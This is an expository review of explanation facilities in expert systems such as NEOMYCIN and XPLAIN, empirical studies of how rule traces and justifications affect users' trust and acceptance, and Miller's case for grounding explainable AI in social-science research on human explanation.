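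A strategic explanation describes the plan by which a program orders its goals and questions. When a user types WHY, NEOMYCIN finds the task that led to the question and the meta-rule that succeeded, then prints the task's purpose and the meta-rule's premise with the details of the case filled in. In the published example, a patient has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. NEOMYCIN answers, "We are trying to characterize the data just obtained and develop the differential," and adds that severity is one feature that characterizes a headache. The differential is the list of diagnoses still under consideration. If the user types WHY again, the explanation moves up to the task of thoroughly considering recent findings, and a third WHY moves it up to the task of identifying the patient's main problem.

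The user can also type ABSTRACT to see the same explanation with its variables unfilled. The program then refers to "a characterizing feature of the recent finding" without mentioning headaches. This version is clumsy, but it describes a habit that a student could apply to any symptom. The same task can also produce different explanations at different times. Later in the consultation, the program asks about fever because fever is strongly associated with infection, and about granulomas (small clusters of inflamed cells) because a history of them makes tuberculosis more likely. Both questions test a hypothesis, but different meta-rules prompted them.

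NEOMYCIN's answers are traces too, since they come from a record of what the program did, but the record now contains the plan because the program reasons about it explicitly. The program still could not explain control that the developers had left implicit. For example, it explored sibling diseases before subtypes only because the developers had put the meta-rules in that order. Hasling and colleagues list the order of the meta-rules and their justifications as things the program might explain in future. They also found in trials that users had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

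### XPLAIN and the record of how a program was written

None of the expert systems that Clancey compared represented support knowledge. William Swartout, then at M.I.T., tried to supply it for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. A helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to the drug, so the program looked for signs of sensitivity and lowered the dose when it found them.

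Swartout had earlier given the advisor an explanation facility that translated its code into English. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reports that they mainly asked how the program calculated something, why its advice was reasonable, and what its questions meant. One user asked why the program had recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The translated code showed the program's method but not this reason. He compares an expert system to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

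His solution was to have a program write the advisor and record its reasons. XPLAIN's automatic programmer, called the Writer, draws on two bodies of knowledge. The first, the domain model, contains facts about causes. For example, high blood calcium, low blood potassium and digitalis itself all increase the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Instructions about what to do come instead from domain principles, general methods that the Writer fills in with facts from the model.

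The domain principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity has three parts. Its goal is to anticipate toxicity. Its domain rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model, in which a finding about the patient causes a dangerous change that a higher level of the drug also causes. Its prototype method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise leave the dose unchanged. When the Writer applies this principle to digitalis, it searches the model for the pattern, finds that high calcium and low potassium both match, and writes a separate step for each.

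The Writer then determines what the advisor should do for a patient with both conditions. It checks in the model that neither condition causes the other and that their combined effect is at least the sum of their separate effects. Both hold, so it arranges the steps in sequence and the advisor reduces the dose twice. Each step must multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one example, a reduction for high calcium takes the dose from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

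The Writer continues in this way from the goal "administer digitalis" down to simple arithmetic, and it saves the whole tree of goals and the facts that matched each pattern. When a physician asks "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree, translates the matching facts into English, and then describes the step. The table shows slightly shortened versions of the old advisor's account of its calcium check and XPLAIN's reply when a user asks why it needs the calcium level.

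| Translated code from the old advisor | Explanation from XPLAIN |
|---|---|
| If serum calcium is greater than 10, or the patient is receiving intravenous calcium, I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75 and add hypercalcemia to the reasons of reduction. Otherwise, I remove hypercalcemia from the reasons and set the factor to 1.00. | The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Increased calcium also causes increased automaticity. Thus, as with decreased potassium, the system reduces the dose if it observes increased calcium. |

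XPLAIN's version includes the medical reason and leaves out the record-keeping. The developer can mark such steps in a domain principle as relevant only to programmers, and XPLAIN omits them from explanations for physicians. The words "as with decreased potassium" appear because XPLAIN had just explained the potassium check and detected that the two were similar. XPLAIN can also describe the general principle behind a set of steps. The old advisor could only list the seven operations in its method for checking sensitivities, without explaining what made something a sensitivity.

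Building XPLAIN also exposed a mistake in the old advisor, which had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing sensitivity to digitalis and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to derive this step from the domain principle, myxedema failed the requirement that its effects add to those of the other conditions. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys rather than making patients more sensitive to it, so it belonged in the advisor's model of excretion. The old explanation facility had displayed the 0.67 but gave no reason to doubt it.

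XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the Digitalis Advisor but not, for example, its routines for judging whether a patient was getting better. It could not explain why two conditions should lead to two dose reductions, although Swartout recognized that this is partly a medical question. The Writer prompted the developer for any numerical weight the advisor needed, so a physician could learn why high calcium lowers the dose but not why the multiplier is 0.8. Swartout makes his case by printing the old and new explanations for comparison, and he reports no trial of the new ones with physicians.

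### What deeper knowledge costs and what it proves

Both repairs required people to supply knowledge that MYCIN and the old advisor had worked without. To build NEOMYCIN, Clancey's group spent many hours with the people who originally wrote MYCIN's rules, working out what each condition was for. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* warns that this can turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge". It also credits the simple, uniform rules with much of MYCIN's success. These rules let the developers build and test the program quickly when little was known about expert systems, and they put its medical knowledge in a form Clancey could examine and criticize.

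Swartout had expected automatic programming to be too hard and had planned to write the justifications by hand. He changed his mind when he found that the knowledge a program needed to explain the advisor was nearly enough to write it. Most of the effort went into deciding how to represent the domain model and the principles. He suspected that no easier method would produce explanations based on real understanding of a program. A system that tried to work out the reasons from finished code would need the same knowledge and would also have to choose between possible readings of the code.

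The extra knowledge is most valuable when a rule doesn't fit the case. A physician who knows that children shouldn't have tetracycline because it stains their teeth also knows to give it to them anyway when they need it for an infection that could kill them. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not.

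Making knowledge explicit can also make a program less adaptable. Clancey's example is NEOMYCIN's practice of asking general questions before specific ones. A developer could replace this practice with the conditions that make it sensible, such as the physician being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. The program would then need data on how common each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry, and it might fail to apply the practice in cases where it would have helped.

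By 1993 Clancey had also changed his view of what a justification establishes. He still accepted the division into strategy, structure and support, though he regretted calling the strategies "domain-independent" when he meant that they were general. The group had treated support knowledge as objective documentation that a rule was correct, but he now called it a design rationale, a record of why people built a model in a certain way. This record should help them improve the model by identifying what was wrong with the previous version. As circumstances change, people can find any number of reasons for or against the same rule.

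In MYCIN's own field, for example, teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research later discredited this explanation, but the sign remained useful because its reliability didn't depend on the explanation.

Clancey's point applies less directly to XPLAIN, because its justifications cite the facts from which the Writer actually derived each step. But the derivation doesn't show that those facts are true. If the domain model had contained a false cause of automaticity, the Writer would have produced a faulty step and XPLAIN would have justified it just as fluently. In the case of myxedema, the failed derivation only showed Swartout where to look, and the correction came from the medical literature. This is close to the use that Clancey recommends for a design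 rationale.

### Trace, justification and strategy

Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) divides expert systems' explanations of their reasoning into three types, which a later experiment with users compared. His example is a program that diagnoses car trouble and has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die. He calls justifications "deep" explanations.

| Type | What it explains | Example | Knowledge needed |
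|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | How the program reached a question or conclusion | You reported that the engine spluttered, and a rule links this to the filter. | The rules and a record of their use |
| Justification | Why a rule is correct | A clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor, so the engine fails. | A causal model of the field |
| Strategic explanation | Why the program pursued its goals in this order | Of the three engine subsystems, I checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed to it. | An explicit plan for ordering tasks |

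Structure does not have its own row. Southwick associates it with the rule trace, but in Clancey's account it mainly supports the other two types of explanation, because a strategy relies on categories and a justification often relates a rule to a broader concept.

Whether an explanation is a trace or a justification depends on how finely the developer has divided the knowledge into rules. In Southwick's logical example, a program derives S from P using two rules, P → R and R → S. A trace lists these rules. A justification of P → R adds an intermediate step, P′, and so replaces the rule with P → P′ and P′ → R. These are also rules, and a user can ask for the reason behind each. If the developer had written them into the program, the trace would have included them.

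Many commercial shells offered only minor variations on the rule trace. Southwick says this is partly because a shell has to work in any field, and shell makers had provided no way to capture the causal models and plans that the other two types of explanation require.

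## Whether rule explanations brought trust and insight

Shell makers built the rule trace into almost every product before anyone had much evidence that it helped users. Dhaliwal, in the 1993 doctoral thesis *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, observes that people had assumed since MYCIN that these systems needed to explain themselves. This belief had inspired much research on how to generate explanations, but it had little theory or evidence behind it. A related assumption was that users would automatically understand a rule trace translated into ordinary English. Elsaesser, in the later 1980s paper *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, traces this assumption to the idea that expert systems solve problems the way people do.

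In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) separate four things an explanation facility might affect: whether people use the explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system, and how they make judgements. Researchers first measured a fifth thing, what people say they want.

### What physicians said they wanted

The MYCIN group's evidence that physicians wanted explanations came from a survey that Teach and Shortliffe reported in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (1981). They sent a questionnaire to physicians registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and to a random sample of Stanford's clinical faculty and nearby affiliated physicians. The respondents were 85 registrants, or 90 per cent of the physicians on the course, and 61 of the 149 people in the second sample. The total was therefore 146,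 although *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives it as 200. Almost half of the respondents had no experience with computers.

One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation program should do or be. The physicians rated each from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the top three items, the bottom three and one from the middle.

| Rank | A consultation program should... | Mean rating |
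|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| 2 | be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 7 | simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| 13 | never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable medical practice | -0.80 |

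Different groups of physicians gave similar ratings. Those in private practice were more pessimistic than academics about how consultation programs would affect medicine, but both groups wanted much the same things from the programs. Half of the people on the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average rating across the 15 items rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and the order of importance did not change.

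The low ratings for never making a mistake don't mean that physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy. A physician who knows that good colleagues sometimes get a diagnosis wrong can accept occasional mistakes from a program and still want it to be right as often as possible. No item covered high accuracy short of perfection, and the physicians never had to choose between an accurate program that couldn't explain itself and a less accurate one that could. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless conclude that physicians will clearly reject a program that gives its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressive. The ratings show a strong preference for explanation, but not that physicians would turn down a good program without it.

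The survey also did not ask physicians what kind of explanation they wanted. A rule trace, a justification and a strategic explanation would all satisfy the top item. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that programs justify their advice in understandable and persuasive terms, preferably adapted to what the user already knows. MYCIN's rule displays fell short on both counts.

Teach and Shortliffe expected a national survey to produce similar results, but admitted they couldn't be certain because nearly all their respondents had some connection with a university. Lacave and Díez (2004) were less cautious. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, they cite the survey as showing that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they can't understand how the machine reached it. But the physicians were giving opinions about consultation programs in general,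 and nobody gave them any advice to accept or reject.

### What changed auditors' agreement

Ye and Johnson (1995) ran the best-known experiment on the three types of explanation that Southwick distinguishes. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, 20 practising auditors in a laboratory evaluated the output of a simulated expert system, which diagnosed problems in auditing tasks and offered traces, justifications and strategic explanations for its conclusions. Ye and Johnson measured how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about these conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications were the most effective type.

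This result supports Clancey and Swartout, who had argued for justifications without testing them on users in this way. It also fits the account of persuasion that Gregor and Benbasat take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in their 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*. In Toulmin's model, an argument moves from data to a claim by means of a warrant, a general licence to draw that kind of conclusion. If someone challenges the warrant, the speaker has to supply backing for it.

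MYCIN's tetracycline rule fits this model. The claim is that this patient should not have tetracycline, the datum is that she is six years old, and the warrant is the rule against giving the drug to children under eight. A trace displays all three, but only a justification includes the backing, which is that the drug harms growing teeth. A user can resolve doubts about the patient's age from the trace, but not doubts about the rule. Gregor and Benbasat therefore expect explanations with adequate justification to produce more trust, agreement and satisfaction.

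With only twenty participants, a few unusual auditors could affect how the three types of explanation ranked. The system was also simulated, so it could display a well-written explanation of any type without doing the reasoning described. The experiment therefore tested how the content of explanations affects belief. It did not test how well a working system could produce them or how faithful they would be to its reasoning.

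Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. This restriction is sensible, but persuasion is also most dangerous in these conditions. An auditor who accepts a poor but well-argued conclusion may never discover the mistake, and so has little opportunity to learn which arguments to distrust. By contrast, an engineer whose program recommends too thin a beam may find out from a load test.

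Later writers tended to drop the restriction. Darlington states in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (2008) that empirical research has "consistently shown" that justifications make non-expert users more likely to accept expert systems. The only study he cites for this is Ye and Johnson's, whose participants were practising auditors.

There is also evidence that justifications improve users' opinions of unrelated features. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, reports that the presence or absence of justifications affected most of the ways users perceived a system, including how easy they thought it was to use. Justifications don't make a program easier to operate, so if they can raise that rating, they can presumably also raise ratings of reliability without giving users any real grounds for them.

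### When agreement is the wrong result

Swinney's *The Explanation Facility and the Explanation Effect*, published in the same year as Ye and Johnson's experiment, treats agreement with a system as a possible problem. Psychologists use the term "explanation effect" for people's tendency to find an outcome more likely after they have explained why it might happen. Swinney asked whether auditors who open an explanation to review a system's conclusion critically would instead become more inclined to agree with it.

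*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, summarizes the design of Swinney's study. Forty-one professional auditors with varying experience received a hypothetical audit, along with the conclusions and explanations of an expert system developed by an outside firm. They don't appear to have operated the system themselves. Swinney compared the system's explanations with ones the auditors generated, considered whether the system's output was positive or negative, and measured how much the auditors agreed with it.

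Ye and Johnson would count a rise in agreement as a success for the explanation facility, but in Swinney's study it could be a sign of a problem. The auditors might agree more because the explanation gave them good reasons, or because thinking about reasons on one side made them less likely to look for reasons on the other. Measuring agreement can't show which of these happened.

Rule traces seem particularly open to the second possibility. MYCIN's answer about *E. coli* listed only the rules in its favour, and a physician would learn about failed rules or rejected organisms only by thinking to ask. Someone who read only that answer would see an accurate account of the case for the conclusion and nothing that might count against it.

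### Length, confidence and the same advice

Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, tested whether the style of an explanation affected how people used the same advice. A DSS, or decision support system, typically calculates its advice from a mathematical model instead of rules. The participants were 116 third-year business students in Turkey who earned course credit.

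Each student received 30 graphs on paper showing how some quantity had changed over time. Each graph came with a forecast of the next value, a range that was supposed to contain that value with 95 per cent probability, and an explanation justifying the forecast. Everyone had the same graphs and forecasts, but the explanations were either short or long and expressed either weak or strong confidence. The students then made their own final forecasts. Gönül and colleagues treated a small change to the system's forecast as acceptance and a large change as rejection.

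The students accepted the ranges more readily when the explanations were long and very confidently worded. Long explanations can contain more information, so the students may have been partly justified in responding to length. Confident wording was a weaker reason to accept the ranges, because it added no information about the graph and did not make the forecast more accurate.

But people who resist advice aren't necessarily exercising good judgement. Gönül and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students who were paid for their performance kept ignoring a system's good advice, even when they could see that it was doing better than they were. Managers who use forecasting software also often adjust its output and end up with worse decisions. When users distrust a system that performs better than they do, an explanation that persuades them to accept more of its advice will usually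 improve their decisions, regardless of why it persuades them.

Two more studies found that explanations increased acceptance. Gönül and colleagues summarize an earlier forecasting experiment by Lawrence and colleagues, in which a technical account of the forecasting method and a managerial account of what the forecast meant each increased acceptance. The technical account resembles a trace and the managerial account a justification, so justifications are not the only explanations that can persuade. In medicine, Darlington cites an evaluation of CAPSULE, a program that advised general practitioners on prescribing, as evidence that a computer's advice is more convincing when it comes with an explanation.

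People also have reasons for taking advice that don't depend on its quality. According to the research that Gönül and colleagues review, people hope to improve their judgement, want to share responsibility for a risky decision, and are reluctant to refuse help altogether. Sharing responsibility could matter a great deal to auditors and physicians, who may have to defend their decisions later. A printed list of reasons helps them do that even if they never checked it.

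### Who opens an explanation, and why

Gregor and Benbasat conclude from their review that people won't use explanations if getting them takes too much effort. They recommend displaying explanations automatically when this isn't too obtrusive, and otherwise providing them through a hypertext link. The dissertation on variations in explanation found differences between automatic and optional explanations, which suggests that having to press even a single key can affect whether a user looks at an explanation.

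By this standard, MYCIN required a lot of effort from physicians, as the long exchange about the blood count showed. It did better on another of Gregor and Benbasat's recommendations, that explanations should be specific to the case. Its WHY and HOW explanations included the patient's findings, whereas many commercial shells used fixed texts that described a rule in the same words every time.

Gregor and Benbasat say users need explanations when something about the system looks wrong to them, when they want to learn, or when they lack specific knowledge they need to help solve the problem. Users who think something looks wrong are already suspicious and will probably read the explanation critically. Automatic display also reaches users who haven't noticed anything wrong. They may benefit from the explanation, but they may also be easier to persuade.

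Experience affects which explanations people choose. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) studied this in novices and experts, and criticized earlier research for relying on simulated systems. Darlington summarizes their results by distinguishing feedforward explanations, which people can read while entering data, from feedback explanations, which they can read once the system has reached its conclusion. In MYCIN, the answer to a WHY question is feedforward, and the answer to a HOW question about the final diagnosis is feedback.

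According to Darlington, experts tended to prefer rule traces after the conclusion. They were more likely than novices to use explanations to resolve disagreements with the system, check its result or explore other diagnoses. Novices used explanations more for learning, chose justifications both before and after the conclusion, and looked up definitions of technical terms while entering data. Darlington presents the experts as physicians, although one of the two studies he relies on for their habits tested a financial analysis program.

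These choices support the rule trace more strongly than Ye and Johnson's experiment does. An expert who already knows why steroids leave a patient open to infection gains little from reading the reason again, but does need to know whether the program took the steroids into account, and a trace shows this. A student needs to learn the reason behind the rule, as Clancey discovered with GUIDON. People may also choose one kind of explanation but be persuaded more by another, because an expert who opens a trace to check a result may be looking for a reason to reject it.

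### Agreement, accuracy and learning

Lacave and Díez argue that users need explanations to reject a system's advice when it is wrong as well as to accept it when it is right. An experiment that measures only agreement can't test both halves of this claim. Suppose a program gives a physician 100 recommendations, each a choice between two treatments, and 80 are right. The table compares the physician's decisions without explanations and with two imaginary kinds of explanation.

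| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Informative explanations | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Misleading explanations | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

A physician decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Informative and misleading explanations both raise agreement from 70 to 80, but the informative ones lead to ten more correct decisions and the misleading ones to ten fewer. An experimenter who recorded only agreement would judge them equally good. Later researchers call it over-reliance when agreement rises and correct decisions fall, as happens with the misleading explanations.

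Ye and Johnson measured belief in a system's conclusions, and Gönül and colleagues measured the size of people's adjustments. Both are forms of agreement, so the experiments are good evidence that explanations can persuade, but much weaker evidence of warranted trust. The participants were few or were students, and they worked on laboratory tasks. None of these historical results applies directly to the machine-learning models that people now try to explain with rules.

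Findings on performance and learning are closer to what the MYCIN group had hoped for. Gregor and Benbasat conclude that studies, mostly of expert systems and similar programs, have shown that suitably designed explanations improve both. That condition matters because a plain rule trace often lacks the justification they recommend. Elsaesser reports preliminary results showing that a facility that explained probability calculations improved the understanding of people with no training in the method. He built it partly because most expert systems didn't explain how a rule changed the certainty of a conclusion, which MYCIN's WHY display also failed to do.

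Dhaliwal and Benbasat give a theoretical reason for expecting these benefits, which Gönül and colleagues set out step by step. In this theory, using explanations leads to learning, which makes people's decisions faster and more accurate and improves their view of the system. Both effects lead them to accept it. But the experiment with confident wording shows that acceptance can rise without the earlier steps, so acceptance alone doesn't show that people have learned something. Researchers have to measure learning separately, for instance by giving people new cases to solve without the program.

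Gregor also ran a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. She was interested in cooperative problem solving, in which the person and the program both contribute to the solution, and argued that people need explanations more in this situation. Gönül and colleagues cite a finding that people who use explanations more also perform better on cooperative tasks. This is encouraging because it concerns performance rather than agreement. But when people choose how many explanations to read, the more capable or careful ones may read more, and they might have done better anyway.

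## Miller's case for starting from how people explain

The experiments with auditors and students measured how a program's explanations affected their readers. Miller, of the University of Melbourne, drew instead on what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) argues that XAI should build on this research. He posted a first version of the paper online in 2017, and a journal published it in 2019.

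### The steps of the argument

Miller's argument has four premises:

1. Explanations of AI systems are for people.
2. People give and judge explanations in regular ways, which reflect certain biases and social expectations.
3. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied these regularities for decades.
4. Most XAI research relies on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

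He concludes that XAI should build on the existing research instead.

Miller treats XAI as a problem of interaction between people and machines that more AI alone will not solve. On this view, an accurate account of a decision isn't enough if the person receiving it can't understand it. The MYCIN group had put accuracy first, but Miller is mostly concerned with users who don't know how the system works. MYCIN's physicians were experts in medicine, but most of them would not have known how its rule interpreter worked.

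Miller reviews an experiment showing that people's judgements about causes can follow a pattern that a list of causes would not show. Samland and Waldmann told participants about a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the stationery cupboard. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and none are left. Participants rated the professor's action as a cause of the shortage more than three times as strongly as the assistant's, although both did the same thing. They seem to have understood "cause" to mean something close to "responsible".

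People may not expect the same things from a machine. Miller's best-known evidence that they do is a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller concludes, following de Graaf and Malle, that people will expect a machine's explanations to use the concepts they use for human behaviour. But people who attribute intentions to shapes in a film may still want a different kind of explanation from a program that recommends antibiotics.

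An experiment by Broekens and colleagues is more relevant because the explanations came from artificial agents, which chose their actions by reasoning about beliefs, desires and intentions. The agents could explain an action by giving its goal, the condition that made it possible, or the action that would come next. If one action was enough to achieve the goal, people found the goal the most suitable explanation. If the action belonged to a longer sequence, they also valued knowing the next step. Miller notes that these results match findings about how people explain each other's actions. The results may carry over more easily to MYCIN, which also worked from goals, than to a program that classifies images.

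To support the premise about existing research, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and presented a smaller number that he judged current and relevant. He concentrated on everyday explanation, meaning explanations of why a particular thing happened rather than of general scientific relationships. A physician who asks why MYCIN recommended a drug for this patient wants an everyday explanation. Clancey's students also wanted to know why steroids make infection more likely in general, and Miller's survey is less useful for that question.

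Miller varies in how strongly he states his conclusion. In the abstract, he presents human explanation as a useful starting point for XAI. In the introduction, he writes that understanding it seems "almost essential", and at the end he accepts that some applications can't use all of his findings. His premises best support the modest version. If people have regular expectations of explanations, designers have good reason to learn what they are. Designers still have to test whether a program that meets those expectations also helps people use its advice well.

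### Listing causes and explaining

Miller draws four main findings from the literature. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the first. They expect an explainer to pick out one or two causes from many, and biases influence the choice. They find causal explanations more satisfying than ones based on probabilities or statistical patterns. Finally, explaining is a social act in which the explainer considers what the other person already believes.

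Miller says all four findings show that listing the causes of an event is not enough to explain it. Finding the causes is called causal attribution. To explain the event, someone must also select the causes that matter for the question and convey them so that the explainee understands. If a program extracts and displays a chain of causes, users may work out an explanation for themselves, but Miller doesn't count the display as an explanation.

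The three rules that MYCIN displayed in the consultation about J. Smith show the difference, because only a reader who already knew the medicine could turn them into an explanation. Each WHY displayed only one step of the chain, so MYCIN did some selecting, but it selected the step by its position in the history tree rather than by what the user needed to know.

Miller's own example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. When the user asks how it found eight legs in a picture, it highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labeled "spider". Finally, the user asks why it didn't classify the animal as an octopus, and it replies that its function is only to classify arthropods.

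Giving these answers requires knowing how the program counts legs, how it learned its categories and what it is for. A record of how it classified one picture would show only how it counts legs. MYCIN's history tree was similarly incomplete because it didn't include the reasons for the rules.

To fill such gaps, Miller proposes giving a program a separate model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation. This model might only approximate the original, and he suggests that even a decision tree, which people can often read directly, could have one. NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN also needed extra knowledge to explain themselves, but NEOMYCIN used it to control the consultation and XPLAIN used it to generate the program. A separate approximate model does neither, so its explanations may be easier to follow but less faithful to how the program makes decisions.

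Miller also says that finding the causes is often the easiest part of explanation, because the underlying model already contains them in an accessible form. This was largely true of MYCIN, which only had to consult its rules and its record of using them. It is much less true of neural networks, which store what they have learned as large sets of numbers that people can't read as reasons. Even a reliable list of causes would be an achievement for a neural network. Miller observes that recent researchers have concentrated on simplifying models of this kind.

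### The "inmates" survey

Miller's evidence that XAI relies on intuition comes from *Explainable AI*, a 2017 workshop paper he wrote with the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg. They borrow an argument from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper blamed badly designed software on programmers making the design decisions and ending up designing for themselves. Miller and his coauthors warn that XAI researchers are doing the same with explanations. The rule trace fits this description well, since it began as Shortliffe's own debugging tool.

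To test the idea, Miller and colleagues examined the "Related Work" list on the website of a 2017 workshop on XAI, as it stood on 16 May. The organizers had asked people to send in relevant papers, but Miller's team hadn't sent any, so their own views couldn't have influenced the selection. Of the 23 papers listed, they excluded one because it was a survey of psychological research on explanation, the kind of work they wanted XAI researchers to read. They judged five others to be off topic, which left 17.

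Miller and colleagues scored each paper on its use of social science. A paper scored 1 if it cited at least one article on how people explain things or attribute causes, provided the article drew on experiments with people. It scored 2 if it also described a method, based on such research, for generating explanations. Any other paper scored 0. They separately recorded whether each paper evaluated its explanations with data from studies of people. The table gives their detailed results for the 17 papers.

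| Criterion | Yes | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites research on how people explain | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Bases a method of explanation on that research | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Evaluates its explanations with studies of people | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The unclear case is a paper on predicting strokes with rules, which cites a 1982 article that Miller and colleagues couldn't find.

The only paper that scored 2 is a review of explanation in case-based reasoning, a technique in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Miller and colleagues excused it from including a study of people because reviews present no algorithm to evaluate. But under their own rules, a paper needs an algorithm to score 2. If they had given the review a 1, none of the 17 papers would have counted as basing its method on research into human explanation. They also write that four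 papers cited relevant research, although their detailed results show five.

None of the 17 papers both cited research on how people explain and evaluated explanations with people. Miller and colleagues recommend both, but they don't discuss this result. Four papers did the evaluation and five others cited the research. Two of those five, a review and a position paper, had nothing to evaluate, but the other three presented methods and reported no study with people.

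A score of 0 doesn't mean that researchers relied on intuition. Ribeiro and colleagues' work on explaining classifiers scored 0 for citations, but they had run several experiments of their own to learn how people evaluate explanations. Miller and colleagues call this work remarkable, and argue that researchers who can't do the same should start from published social science. A paper could also score 1 for a single reference that had no effect on its method.

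Miller and colleagues describe the survey as "merely illustrative" and say it reflects many other papers they have read. Seventeen papers from one list are too few to establish what most of a field was doing, even in 2017. The survey better supports the narrower claim that most of the papers XAI researchers were recommending to one another did not cite research on human explanation. It also didn't compare the quality of the explanations, so it can't show whether papers with higher scores produced better ones.

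In his longer paper, Miller says cautiously that most XAI research "seems to use" researchers' intuitions. He was blunter in a talk abstract in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), where he described most work in XAI as "ignorant of the social sciences".

### What Miller says about expert systems

Miller mainly criticises recent XAI. He cites the MYCIN book as part of a burst of work on explanation that later slowed, but he doesn't analyse MYCIN's explanations. According to Miller, the research on expert systems came before much of the social science on explanation, so newer theories can give XAI a better basis. He adds that researchers still have a lot to learn from the early systems about design and implementation. He never calls rule explanations impoverished, and anyone who cites him for that claim is applying his criteria to programs he did not examine.

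The dates support Miller, because many of the theories he relies on appeared after the MYCIN group had finished its explanation facility in 1976. They include Hilton and Slugoski's work on abnormal causes (1986), Hesslow's account of how people select causes (1988), Lipton's essay on contrastive explanation (1990), Hilton's on explanation as conversation (1990) and Malle's book on how people explain behaviour (2004). The group could, however, have read Heider's work on how people perceive each other's actions, or the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which appeared in 1975.

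If the group had looked for a theory of explanation, it might well have found the one that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. They held that explaining a fact means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. A rule trace looks rather similar, with the rule in place of the law and the patient's findings as the conditions, although MYCIN's conclusions were usually uncertain. Miller and colleagues now advise XAI researchers to avoid this theory, because later work found problems with it and most researchers no longer accept it as an account of how people explain. So taking a leading theory of explanation seriously in the 1970s could have strengthened the case for displaying rules. XAI researchers who adopt today's theories run some risk that later work will find problems with those too.

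Miller thinks early researchers were ahead of recent ones in treating explanation as an interaction. He points to Cawsey's EDGE and a system by Moore and Paris, both from the early 1990s, which represented what the user knew and planned explanations as dialogues. He suggests that builders of symbolic programs could focus on interaction because the reasoning they had to explain was already fairly easy to interpret. However, these systems differed greatly from plain rule traces. They were used mainly in areas such as tutoring rather than in programs that explained their own decisions, and Cawsey evaluated EDGE only informally with a few people.

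### BLAH and the early study of human explanation

The charge of relying on intuition fits the MYCIN group in one respect. The group used the word "intuition" for its belief that every physician would want explanations, and its later survey didn't ask how physicians explain things to each other.

The charge doesn't apply to BLAH, a program that Weiner described in 1980. According to Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Weiner based its approach on a series of psycholinguistic studies, one of them Weiner's own, of how people explain decisions, choices and plans to one another. The studies found, for example, that people describe the differences between alternatives before the similarities, and BLAH's explanations used the same order.

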